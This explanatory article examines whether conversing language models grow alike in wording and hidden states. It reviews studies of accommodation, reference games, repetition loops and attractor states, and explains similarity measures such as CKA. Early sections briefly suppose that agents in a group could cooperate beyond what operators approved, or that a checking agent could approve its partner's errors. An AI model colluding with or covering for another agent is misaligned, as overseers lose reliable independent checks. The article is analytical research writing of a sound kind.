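# Internal convergence between conversing language models, and what it would mean for groups of AI agents

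## What it would mean for two conversing models to converge

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picking one and adding it to the text. When two such models converse, each model's output becomes part of the other's input. The internal convergence hypothesis is that the models' internal computations, as well as their words, grow more alike as the conversation goes on.

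The hypothesis matters mostly for groups of AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with some independence and advise, check or bargain with one another in ordinary text. If talking made these agents more alike internally, they might come to share each other's errors or cooperate in ways their operators never approved. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and a confusing one because researchers use "alignment", "synchrony" and "convergence" for several different things.

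### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers called the token's hidden state (papers also use "activation" or "internal representation"). Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released for anyone to download, has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at each. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state of the last token in a long message reflects the text before it. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the latest token's hidden state at the last layer.

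A model's replies depend partly on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer set during training. In an ordinary deployment, these stay fixed during a conversation. When a user corrects a model, the correction works because it becomes part of the context, the text from which the model computes its next reply. If two deployed models converge, the cause must therefore be in their contexts.

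As two models converse, each produces a growing series of internal states rather than a single state that drifts. These models process text from left to right, so later text doesn't alter the state at an earlier token. To look for convergence, a researcher compares the two agents' states at an early turn and again at a later one, and checks whether the match has become closer.

### One exchange, step by step

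In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play characters in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment for social role-play. In their illustration, Gwen wants to sell a television for more than $400 and Oliver wants to buy it for less than $450. Neither character can see the other's goal. Suppose model A plays Gwen and model B plays Oliver.

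A's turn begins with a prompt that holds Gwen's profile, her goal and the conversation so far. A computes hidden states for the whole prompt. Zhang and colleagues record the states in every layer at the prompt's last token, because that position integrates information from everything before it. A then generates a message, one token at a time, asking for $500. The simulation software copies the message into B's context, which also holds Oliver's profile, his goal and the same conversation history. B computes its own hidden states from this text, using its own weights, and offers $350. The offer enters A's context, and the cycle repeats until the two settle on $420.

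Text is the only channel between the two models. B doesn't receive A's hidden states, Gwen's $400 minimum, or the messages A could have sent but didn't. If quite different states in A had led to the same message, B's states would have been exactly the same. The channel is also narrow. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most 17 bits, while the hidden state at a single layer takes up 65,536 bits in a 16-bit number format. Much of the hidden state is redundancy or rounding noise, so the real gap is smaller.

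In symbols, the two agents' states at turn *t* are

h_A(t) = f_A(P_A, X_t)  and  h_B(t) = f_B(P_B, X_t)

where f_A and f_B are the models with their fixed weights, P_A and P_B are the private texts (profile and goal), and X_t is the transcript up to that turn. Only X_t changes as the conversation proceeds, and apart from the latest message it is the same for both agents. Convergence means that the similarity of h_A(t) and h_B(t) rises with *t*. It may rise merely because both agents process the same lengthening text, which is the shared-input confound.

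### Four notions that are easy to confuse

The television sale can keep apart four things that discussions of this subject often merge. For simplicity, let each agent's hidden state be a single number at each turn, and let two states count as similar when the numbers lie close together. (For real hidden states researchers use scores such as CKA, centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1.)

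*Prior similarity* is how alike two models' hidden states are on the same inputs, measured without any conversation between them. If A and B are copies of one model, their hidden states match exactly on a set of test sentences. They match before A and B start negotiating a sale, when neither has a partner's state to predict or a price to agree on, and there has been no dialogue during which the match could improve.

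*Convergence* is an increase in the similarity of the two agents' hidden states over the turns of a dialogue. Suppose now that A and B are different models, and that we run the sale many times and it always falls through. A's number falls from around 10 at the first turn to around 6 by the eighth, while B's rises from around 0 to around 4. At any given turn, the numbers still vary from one sale to the next, but they vary independently, so knowing A's number at turn eight doesn't help predict B's.

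*Synchrony* is how well one agent's hidden state predicts its partner's at a matching turn, whether or not the two are similar. Suppose each agent's hidden state is a single number, and B's is always 100 minus five times A's. When A's is 1, B's is 95, and when A's is 3, B's is 85. A's number predicts B's perfectly, but the two stay far apart from the first turn to the last.

*Behavioural agreement* means that two agents state the same answer or stance. Gwen's and Oliver's profiles might both mention that such televisions sell for $420, and both agents might propose that price in their first message. Their hidden states can still stay dissimilar and vary independently throughout the conversation.

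In this last case the agents agree completely, but neither influenced the other, so there is no coupling. Coupling is the wider term for any dependence of one agent's states or outputs on the other's that arises from their interaction. A common cause can also produce convergence or synchrony, so neither is enough to show that the agents are coupled.

Human conversation offers less artificial examples. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, describe two speakers who both talk about John without realising that they have different Johns in mind, so they use the same words without sharing an understanding. Conversely, to disagree about whether the Conservative or Labour party is better, two people must share an understanding of whom the names refer to and roughly what each party stands for. Two models might likewise have similar hidden states for most of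 what they process and still take opposite sides, if the stance accounts for only a small part of the state.

### Two copies of the same model

Many groups of agents consist of several instances of one model, which have the same weights but separate contexts. Two instances converge fully if they process the same sequence of tokens, because they then compute the same hidden states, up to numerical noise.

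The noise comes from rounding. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add a list of numbers can slightly change the sum. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a server often processes prompts from several users in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers when it is run again.

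Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three models on identical text and changed only the batch size. With 32-bit numbers, at least 99.9% of the hidden-state vectors at the end of the prompt were bit-for-bit identical for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, the vectors shifted by about 1% of their length in those two models and by half that in the smaller Gemma-3-4B. The shifts had no consistent direction and barely grew from layer to layer, and CKA between the runs stayed at 0.995 or above. This variation is the noise floor for comparing two instances of one model, so a 1% difference between them needs no explanation in terms of roles or influence.

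Rounding has larger effects once the models generate text. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of the inputs, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the paired runs had diverged. No runs diverged with 32-bit numbers. But these copies ran in parallel, each continuing its own text. In a conversation, each copy receives what the other writes, so they share one transcript. Rounding can therefore change the course of the conversation without making the two copies less alike.

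Two instances with identical contexts therefore start at the maximum of similarity and have no room to converge. In practice their contexts differ in a few places:

- The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation, may give each instance a different role or goal.
- Chat formats label each message by its source. A's messages carry the "assistant" label in A's own context and usually the "user" label in B's.
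- An instance may have private notes, such as a plan or a stretch of reasoning that it wrote before replying and did not send.

Apart from rounding, every difference between the two instances' states comes from these texts and labels. If each agent in the television sale has 300 tokens of private text and the transcript has grown to 3,000 tokens, ten elevenths of each context is shared. Convergence between instances would mean that the 300 private tokens affect the states less as the transcript lengthens. This is plausible but not inevitable, because a model can keep drawing heavily on a short instruction at the top of a long context, and the seller's and buyer's plans may diverge as the bargaining gets harder. An experimenter can test whether a difference comes from the contexts by giving B a copy of A's context, including the labels, which should return the similarity to its maximum.

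Different models have no such fixed point. Llama-3.2-3B has fewer layers than Llama-3-8B (28 versus 32) and shorter hidden-state vectors, so there is no direct way to subtract one model's states from the other's. Any claim about their similarity depends on the measure chosen.

### Human dialogue and brain-to-brain coupling

The idea that conversation brings two minds' representations together comes from psychology. Pickering and Garrod's theory of interactive alignment holds that people in dialogue come to have the same representations at many levels, from pronunciation and grammar up to the "situation model", a person's working picture of what the conversation is about. Pickering and Garrod distinguish this alignment from coordination, which ballroom dancers and two lumberjacks using a two-handed saw also achieve.

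The proposed mechanism is priming. Hearing an expression activates a representation in the listener, who is then more likely to use it when speaking. The process is automatic, and alignment at one level encourages alignment at others. Part of the evidence comes from a game in which two players in separate rooms described their positions in a maze. Some pairs talked about shapes, such as an upside-down T, and others about paths from a corner, but both members of a pair settled on the same scheme. In another experiment, someone working with the experimenters read scripted descriptions of pictures to participants. Those who heard "the cowboy offering the robber the banana" tended to reuse that sentence structure when describing their own pictures, and did so more often when the verb was the same.

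Pickering and Garrod contrast interactive alignment with an older view in which the speaker encodes a message, the listener decodes it, and only the utterance links these otherwise isolated processes. Two conversing models fit the older view in that only text passes between them. But they also meet one condition for interactive alignment, that understanding and production draw on the same representations, because each model uses one network to process its partner's message and write its reply. This is a reason to expect something like priming in models, though it is not evidence that their states converge.

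Neuroscientists later looked for the effect in brain activity. Stephens, Silbert and Hasson (2010), in *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication*, scanned a woman as she told an unrehearsed story, then scanned 11 people as they listened to the recording. They used the speaker's activity, shifted by up to six seconds in either direction, to predict the listeners' activity in the same brain areas. The prediction worked across a wide set of areas, and in most of them the listeners lagged by one to three seconds. It failed when listeners who knew no Russian heard a Russian story, and when the team compared the speaker's activity during one story with the listeners' activity during another. The second control is especially useful because it keeps the same speaker and listeners and removes only the shared content. The listeners could not affect the speaker, so the coupling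 ran in one direction.

*Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 30 pairs of people who talked freely about set topics while both partners were in brain scanners. The team turned each transcript into word representations from GPT-2, an early language model, and fitted a mapping from those representations to one person's brain activity while speaking. They then tested whether the mapping predicted the partner's activity while listening. It did, most clearly in areas that other research has linked to social cognition. The team also compared the fitted mappings of real partners with those of pseudo-pairs, participants who had not talked to each other. The pseudo-pairs' mappings were already similar across many language areas, and the real partners' were more similar still. Most studies of models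 need the same comparison, because only the similarity beyond that of pseudo-pairs can reflect the conversation. Some of that additional similarity may come from having processed the same words.

Both of these studies are about prediction, so they are studies of synchrony in the sense above. Shen and Koike (2026), in *How Representational Geometry Aligns Between Brains and Anchors to Semantics*, note that earlier work had shown synchrony in time between brains but left unclear whether the arrangement of what the brains represent also aligns during live talk. Similarity has not always risen over a conversation in studies that tracked it. Speer, Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperscanning shows friends explore and strangers converge in conversation*, found that brain activity grew more alike between strangers but less alike between friends.

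### Where the comparison with brains fails

A brain stays active between turns, and the conversation changes it. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, describe its language network as having "continuously evolving plasticity". Sievers, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus-building conversation leads to neural alignment*, tested how conversation affects later brain activity. They scanned business students watching ambiguous film clips, had small groups discuss the clips until they reached a consensus, and scanned the students again. Brain activity within a group had become more alike when its members saw the same clips, and it was also more alike for new clips from the same films that they had not discussed. In a control group that skipped the discussion, similarity mostly fell.

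Deployed models have no counterpart to this. If an operator restarted A and B after the television sale and gave them a new text, the text would produce the same hidden states as it would have before the sale. Even during the sale, A does nothing while B computes. The operator could delete A after every turn and rebuild it from its private text and the transcript, and its next reply would start from the same states, up to rounding. Convergence can outlast a conversation only if a developer trains the models on the transcript or an agent saves notes, which are also text, for a later context.

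For groups of agents, convergence matters mainly within one long task. An agent that checks another's work is useful largely because it makes different errors. If its internal states moved towards the other agent's, it might approve more of that agent's mistakes. When agents negotiate for opposed parties, the worry is that they will cooperate too much. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports that, among 276 pairs of models in eight games, those with more similar representations cooperated more and produced less novel output.

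## What transcripts show: do the models' words grow alike?

Much of the evidence on conversing models concerns their wording, because anyone can read a transcript but researchers can record hidden states only from models they can run themselves. Linguists call it linguistic convergence, or accommodation, when a speaker's vocabulary, grammar or sentence length becomes more like a conversation partner's.

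Many studies of linguistic convergence test whether each reply resembles the message before it more than chance would predict. A model could pass that test at every turn and still resemble its partner no more at the end than at the beginning. To parallel the convergence of hidden states, the models' wording would have to grow more similar over the conversation.

### Adapting to a partner's style

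One way to look for adaptation is to give two agents different styles and let them talk. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave 17 agents identical instructions except for a description of how each one speaks, and had every pair discuss what makes a day a good day. They excluded twelve conversations that ended in repeating patterns, which left 124 to analyse.

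Software broke each conversation down into grammatical rules, such as building a noun phrase from an article, an adjective and a noun. For each rule that an agent used in the second half of a conversation, the team checked whether its partner had used the rule in the first half, then made the same check against a speaker from an unrelated conversation. This comparison was needed because copies of GPT-4o share many habits and would repeat each other's grammar even if they had never conversed. For a rule of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22% higher within the same conversation. The same method gave about 26% for 650 human telephone calls.

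The team also generated 506 usable conversations between one pair of agents and compared their grammar in successive sections of 200 words. The difference shrank throughout, most at the start. The trend is real, but the test had no unrelated conversations for comparison. Both agents may have been drifting from their assigned styles towards GPT-4o's usual one, which would have made their grammar more alike even if neither had influenced the other.

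An earlier experiment found a much larger effect from a single exchange. In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to play either a "creative" or an "analytical" character and write a personal story. A simple classifier, given only how often each story used various categories of words, identified the character with 98.5% accuracy. When each agent first read a story by an agent of the other type, accuracy fell to 66.15%. The creative agents' word use shifted more than the analytical agents' did.

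This was barely a conversation, because the influence ran only from the finished story to its reader. The agents also took personality tests, with different results. The creative agents' answers stayed stable, while the analytical agents' answers moved towards the creative profile. The analytical agents' answers moved even further when the agents had written alone, so Frisch and Giulianelli attributed the shift to inconsistency rather than to the partner.

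### Matching people more closely than people do

To judge how much adaptation is a lot, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, put sixteen models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families into existing human conversations. The conversations came from three collections of English dialogue: everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. Each model read at least five turns and then took over one speaker's part.

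The team compared each reply with the preceding message on four features: length, function words (such as pronouns and articles), proper nouns, and the share of words that were new. The length score, for example, is 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the two lengths, so a ten-word reply to a thirty-word message scores 0.5. Two baselines give such scores a meaning:

- The random baseline replaces the reply with a line from another conversation in the same collection. It shows how much similarity arises merely because all the lines come from the same kind of dialogue.
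- The human baseline is the line that the original speaker produced at that point. It shows how far a person adapted to the same message.

Across the 48 combinations of sixteen models and three collections, the models exceeded the random baseline on proper nouns in all 48, on reuse of words in 41 and on length in 39. They matched the preceding message more closely than the original speaker had in 38 combinations for reuse of words and 30 for length, but only 17 for proper nouns. Models further trained to follow instructions generally converged less than models trained only to continue text, except on proper nouns, which the instruction-trained models repeated more than people did.

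Some of this excess is an artefact. The largest Llama model without instruction training used fewer quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many", than people did, by a similar margin whether or not the preceding message contained one. Only 27% of the preceding messages contained one, so a model that tends to leave quantifiers out will match most of those messages and appear to over-converge.

On most features, a model's first reply resembled the earlier lines of the speaker it had replaced more than the other speaker's, so the models were not simply imitating whoever had just spoken. Blevins and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity to context comes from training on complete documents, often by a single author, where a consistent style helps predict the next word. If so, the models adapt to the text in their context, and the partner influences them by supplying some of it.

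Real conversations with ChatGPT show the same excess. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measures the increase in the probability that a reply contains a feature when the preceding message contains it. For common nouns in English, the increase averaged 44 percentage points for ChatGPT and 14 for its users. For people talking to other people, it was between 10 and 13. In seven other languages, ChatGPT also matched its users more than they matched it.

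The slopes showed no consistent trend over the turns. Of 32 combinations of language, speaker and feature, 10 had a significant slope, some upward and some downward. Blevins points out that this doesn't rule out growing similarity. If a speaker adopts a few of the partner's words at every turn and keeps using them, the two vocabularies merge even if the rate of adoption stays constant.

The answer depends on which feature is measured. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided conversations into eight phases and tracked the complexity of each speaker's sentences on four measures, including the depth of the grammatical tree. They shuffled the order of the turns to see how often convergence would appear by chance. Pairs of people converged, especially when they had a task to do. People and chatbots did not converge on any single measure, but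 a joint analysis of all four found a distinct pattern of convergence. The result is compatible with people and chatbots sharing grammar, because two speakers can borrow each other's constructions while one keeps writing more complex sentences.

The choice of model may matter too. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports on 1,270 conversations between agents playing characters of unequal rank, such as a school principal and a teacher. In all the models except OpenAI's GPT models, both characters adapted strongly to each other's use of language. But Kandra and colleagues found adaptation in GPT-4o's grammar, so measuring a single feature of language isn't enough to tell whether a model adapts.

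### Reference games and conceptual pacts

In the tests so far, a model that matched the style of any text would do as well as one that had built up shared wording with a particular partner. Reference games can separate the two. One player describes a picture so that the other can pick it out from a set. The pictures are usually tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes and have no standard names. Over repeated rounds, people's descriptions get shorter, so that a long first description of a dinosaur-like shape ends up as "the dinosaur".

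Psychologists call such a label a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners on what to call something. A convention, in the strict sense, is shared by a whole community and outlasts any one pair. If a label is a pact, two players who have each described the same shape to someone else should not use the same label for it.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested this with 45 pairs of agents running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and recordings of 42 human pairs. They compared real pairs with pseudo-pairs, made by matching players who had described the same shape at a similar stage of different games. Among people, the odds that a turn contained vocabulary shared with the partner were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-pairs. Among the agents, there was no detectable difference between the two, with shared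 vocabulary in an average of 97.9% of turns in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-pairs.

The agents' descriptions didn't shrink much either. By the ninth of ten equal parts of a game, people used about 30% as many content words per round as they had at the start, while the agents still used about 90% as many. Agents averaged 59 tokens per turn and people averaged 7. Each time the agents identified a shape, they described its geometry at length.

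With messages this long, almost any two descriptions of a shape will share a word. A score of 0.98 leaves almost no room for real partners to score higher than strangers, so the measure could have missed modest adaptation to a specific partner. A finer count of how much vocabulary the partners reused did show a small gap in the middle rounds. The agents also had little opportunity to form pacts, because each game stopped as soon as an agent gave away a shape's code name, and a shape came up only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people.

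Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion with the same model in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Their pairs played 50 rounds, with each of ten tangrams appearing five times. The players swapped roles, and after every round they learned which picture was the target and which one their partner had chosen. Pairs of GPT-5 agents began with 56% accuracy and reached 99% by the fourth block of ten rounds. Human pairs rose from 81% to 93%. Mixed pairs rose only from 54% to about 70%.

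Human pairs cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6, while GPT-5 pairs went from 58 to 56. Yet the GPT-5 pairs were the most consistent. By the final block, their successive descriptions of the same picture overlapped about twice as much as those of human pairs. In a second experiment, instructions to be brief and use analogies made GPT-5's messages as short as a person's, but mixed pairs were still less accurate and had less overlap than human pairs.

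Jones and colleagues argue that the agents built real conventions, since two copies that merely thought alike should have understood each other from the start. Their argument is also supported by how GPT-5 agents playing together repeated a description more closely if it had worked the last time. The agents might have been using their history, but the same pattern would appear if easy pictures tend to get descriptions that both work and stay the same.

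Both studies found that GPT-5 pairs coordinate without becoming brief. They differ on what the coordination depends on, but they measured different things. Jones and colleagues showed that experience of the game improves accuracy, while Wang, Mishra and colleagues showed that sharing this experience with a particular partner doesn't noticeably increase the overlap in vocabulary. Both can be true if any two copies of GPT-5 that go through a similar game settle on similar descriptions. Such copies would have something closer to a convention than a pact, and their shared habits would also explain why people couldn't join in.

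In one conflicting result, from Wang, Mishra and colleagues, the agents' success fell as the game went on. But the researchers chose high reasoning effort, and the agents succeeded in 96% of the first 20 rounds, so there was little left to learn. Jones and colleagues used low effort and repeated each picture more often. A direct test would be to swap partners between experienced GPT-5 pairs halfway through a game. If accuracy held up, that would show the agents had not needed a pact.

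### Repetition loops

Sometimes two models' words become nearly identical. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, neither of which was trained as a chat assistant. They ran 50 conversations, each starting from a different sentence and lasting 25 turns, with one message from each model per turn. In 35 of the conversations, the models fell into a loop and repeated the same or similar text. One conversation began with the atmosphere of train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of local places the writer likes to visit.

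The set-up made loops likely. Each model received only the other's latest message, limited to 50 tokens, and no instructions. Once a message consisted of one repeated phrase, the next model had nothing else to continue. The experiment also lacked a condition in which one model continued its own text, so it can't show that having a partner contributed to the collapse. Loops do occur in better conditions, but less often. Kandra and colleagues discarded 12 of 136 GPT-4o conversations in their main experiment because they looped, and 14 of 520 in their other experiment.

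### Attractor states

A conversation can also settle into a recognisable style or theme without repeating itself word for word. Researchers call this an attractor state, a general term for a condition that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The best-known case comes from Anthropic's May 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4. The company connected two instances of the model and told them little more than that they could do as they liked. In at least 90% of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to effusive gratitude and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation.

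Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role, so it didn't depend on an open-ended chat with a copy. Instances that could end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began.

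Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, asked what happens when models with different attractors talk to each other. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent arguing for the proposition and one against. Each model debated a copy of itself, which showed where it ended up without a different model's influence, and seven models also debated one another in 17 pairings. A separate program turned every message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.

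The models ended their debates with themselves in different regions of this space, and repeated runs ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping's score for the separation between regions is weak evidence, however. They count any value above 1 as separation, but two identical clouds of points would score 2, and half the models scored less than that. The models' habits are more convincing evidence that they differ. A judge model rated Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, at 0.331 for comments about the conversation itself, and the next-highest model at 0.116.

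To measure whether two models drew together, Ko and Geiping compared the distance between their last messages when they debated each other with the distance when each debated itself:

contraction = 1 − (distance after debating each other) / (distance after debating themselves)

The contraction averaged 23.6% over the 17 pairs. It ranged from 68.0% for two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. Part of this contraction probably reflects subject matter, because the last two messages of one debate respond to the same exchange, while the comparison messages come from two separate debates.

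Some models were also influenced more than others. Ko and Geiping scored each model's movement from 0 (it ended where it does with a copy of itself) to 1 (it ended level with its partner's usual endpoint). GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. A message equally far from both endpoints would score 0.5 whether or not the partner had any effect, so the differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves. These differences fit the change in the models' habits, as Claude Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation more than they did with copies of themselves.

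The models' positions on the topic did not follow the same pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral answers whichever side they had to argue. Grok's messages came to resemble its opponents', but its stance stayed far from theirs.

### From words to hidden states

A model computes its words from its hidden states, so a change in wording carries some information about those states. When GPT-4o repeated a partner's grammar more often than a stranger's, the partner's messages must have affected its hidden states, which is an unsurprising kind of coupling.

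Two agents' words can grow alike without their states becoming more alike, because very different hidden states can lead to the same word. This can easily happen through copying. Language models can look back at any earlier token in their context, which, as Jones and colleagues note, may allow them to recall previous descriptions without error. If Gwen called her television "barely used", Oliver's model could repeat the phrase while its hidden states still reflected a buyer's budget and plan. Two agents can also take opposite sides while their states stay alike in most respects.

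Embeddings have the same problem. Ko and Geiping track their debates in the "latent space" of a separate model that processed the finished messages. That model can detect similar meaning in different words, but it can't detect anything the debaters computed and did not write down.

Similar wording can even make hidden states harder to interpret. If a researcher recorded the hidden states of the two models studied by Maiti and colleagues, the states would probably become more similar as the conversation began to loop, but the shared-input confound alone could explain the increase.

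## How hidden states are compared over a dialogue

To test whether two agents' internal states grow more alike, a researcher chooses a layer, a token position (often the last token before a reply) and a turn, then records both agents' hidden states at that point in many conversations. Each row of table X holds agent A's hidden state in one conversation, and the same row of table Y holds agent B's. Several measures can score how well the two tables match, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

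### Cosine similarity

The simplest measure compares two hidden states entry by entry:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The formula only makes sense if each entry of one vector plays the same role as the corresponding entry of the other. This is true for two instances of one model but not for two different models, even when their vectors have the same length, because the role of each entry depends on randomness in training.

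A high cosine between the hidden states of two instances can also be uninformative. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a text and got cosines of about 1.000 for almost any two words, even random pairs. The first token's hidden state was so large that it dominated every average, and leaving it out solved the problem. A more general precaution is to subtract the average hidden state over all conversations before computing the cosine.

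### Linear CKA

Different models need a measure that doesn't match up individual entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing how each model arranges a set of inputs: which ones it places close together and which far apart. Their measure, linear CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The researcher first centres each column of X and Y by subtracting its average. For every pairing of a column of X with a column of Y, YᵀX then holds the sum of their products over all the inputs. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

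Suppose three inputs are compared and each model's hidden state is a single number, already centred. Model A gives (1, 0, −1) and model B gives (2, 0, −2). YᵀX is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, XᵀX is 2 and YᵀY is 8, so CKA is 4² / (2 × 8) = 1. The second input is midway between the other two in both models, and CKA ignores the difference in scale. If B gives (1, −2, 1) instead, YᵀX is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so CKA is 0. The first and third inputs, which are furthest apart in A, have the same value in B.

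CKA ignores changes of scale. It also ignores rotations, which mix the entries but preserve the distances between inputs, so it is suitable for comparing models that store similar information in different entries. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting weights, which earlier measures failed to do.

Because centring removes each agent's average, CKA does not measure how close the two agents' hidden states are. When each hidden state is a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two agents' numbers. In the earlier illustration of synchrony, B's number was always 100 minus five times A's, so CKA is 1 even though the numbers are far apart. In the illustration of convergence, the two numbers drew together but varied independently, so CKA stays near 0 throughout.

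When the rows are conversations, a rising CKA means the conversations with similar hidden states in A are increasingly those with similar hidden states in B. It doesn't mean the two models' hidden states have moved closer together.

### Why CKA needs many conversations

With few inputs, the standard version of CKA gives high scores to unrelated data. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give an approximation for two tables of random numbers. When both have N rows and P columns, it simplifies to

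CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With hidden states of 4,096 entries, pure noise scores about 0.98 over 100 conversations, 0.80 over 1,000, and 0.29 over 10,000. Real hidden states usually have fewer independent directions than entries, so the inflation is smaller, but a high score from 100 conversations means little by itself.

Tracking CKA by turn needs hundreds or thousands of conversations aligned at the same turn, because each conversation supplies only one row per turn. Pooling the turns would give more rows but hide any trend. It would also raise the CKA score if both agents' states simply changed as their contexts got longer.

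Conversations also end at different times. If 450 reach the first turn and only 50 reach the eighth, the approximation rises from 0.90 to 0.99 for random data, which would look like convergence. The rows should therefore come from the same conversations at every turn. Even then, conversations that last eight turns may be unusual, perhaps because the agents found it hard to agree.

There are two main remedies for the inflation. One is a debiased version of CKA, which Murphy and colleagues found gave scores near zero for random tables of any width. (Chun (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, offers a further correction for when a researcher records only some of the entries.) The other is a permutation test, which shuffles the rows of Y so that A's state in one conversation lines up with B's state in another. The p-value is

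p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (K + 1)

where K is the number of shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, p can't fall below about 0.001.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out another source of inflation in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, so some will score well by chance. To account for this, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima.

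A significant result shows only that the two agents' states are related in some way. Conversation partners will almost always produce one, because they have read the same transcript.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each agent, the researcher calculates how dissimilar its states are for every pair of inputs, for example as

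D(i, j) = 1 − correlation(h_i, h_j)

where h_i is the agent's hidden state for input i. The score is the correlation between A's list of dissimilarities and B's. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. RSA can compare any two systems that respond to the same inputs, including people, because a person's ratings can supply the dissimilarities.

In the three-input example, A's values are (1, 0, −1), so the distance is 1 between the first and second inputs, 1 between the second and third, and 2 between the first and third. For B's values (1, −2, 1), the same distances are 3, 3 and 0. The first and third inputs are the furthest apart in A and the closest together in B, so the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is −1. CKA was 0 for the same values. Because the two measures can give different results, a study should choose its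 measure before seeing the data.

### Predicting one state from the other

A researcher can also ask how well A's hidden state predicts B's, which is a test of synchrony. An affine map multiplies A's state x by a table of weights W and adds a constant b:

predicted y = xW + b

The researcher chooses W and b to minimise the squared errors plus a penalty λ‖W‖², which discourages large weights. The score is the share of the variation in B's states that the map explains:

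R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of B's states from their average)

The test must use conversations that were not used in the fitting. With 4,096 entries and only 100 conversations, an unpenalised map can usually fit B's states perfectly even if they are random. On new conversations, its R² would be near zero or negative, where a negative value means it does worse than guessing the average every time. All the turns of a conversation must also stay on the same side of the split between fitting and test data, because they share most of their text. Zhang and colleagues follow both rules when they compute their synchrony score, SyncR².

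Unlike CKA, which is symmetric, predicting one model's state from the other's can work better in one direction. If A's state reflects both the price and how friendly the exchange is, and B's reflects only the price, A's state can predict B's perfectly, but B's can predict only part of A's.

### Mutual information

An affine map can miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. Mutual information can detect any kind of statistical dependence:

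I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits. Mutual information is how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. It is zero only if the two states are independent.

In the earlier three-input example, with each input equally likely, B's number is 1 when A's is 1 or −1, and −2 when A's is 0. The best straight line for predicting B from A is flat, so R² is 0, just as CKA was. But A's number determines B's exactly, so the mutual information equals B's entropy, which is 0.92 bits.

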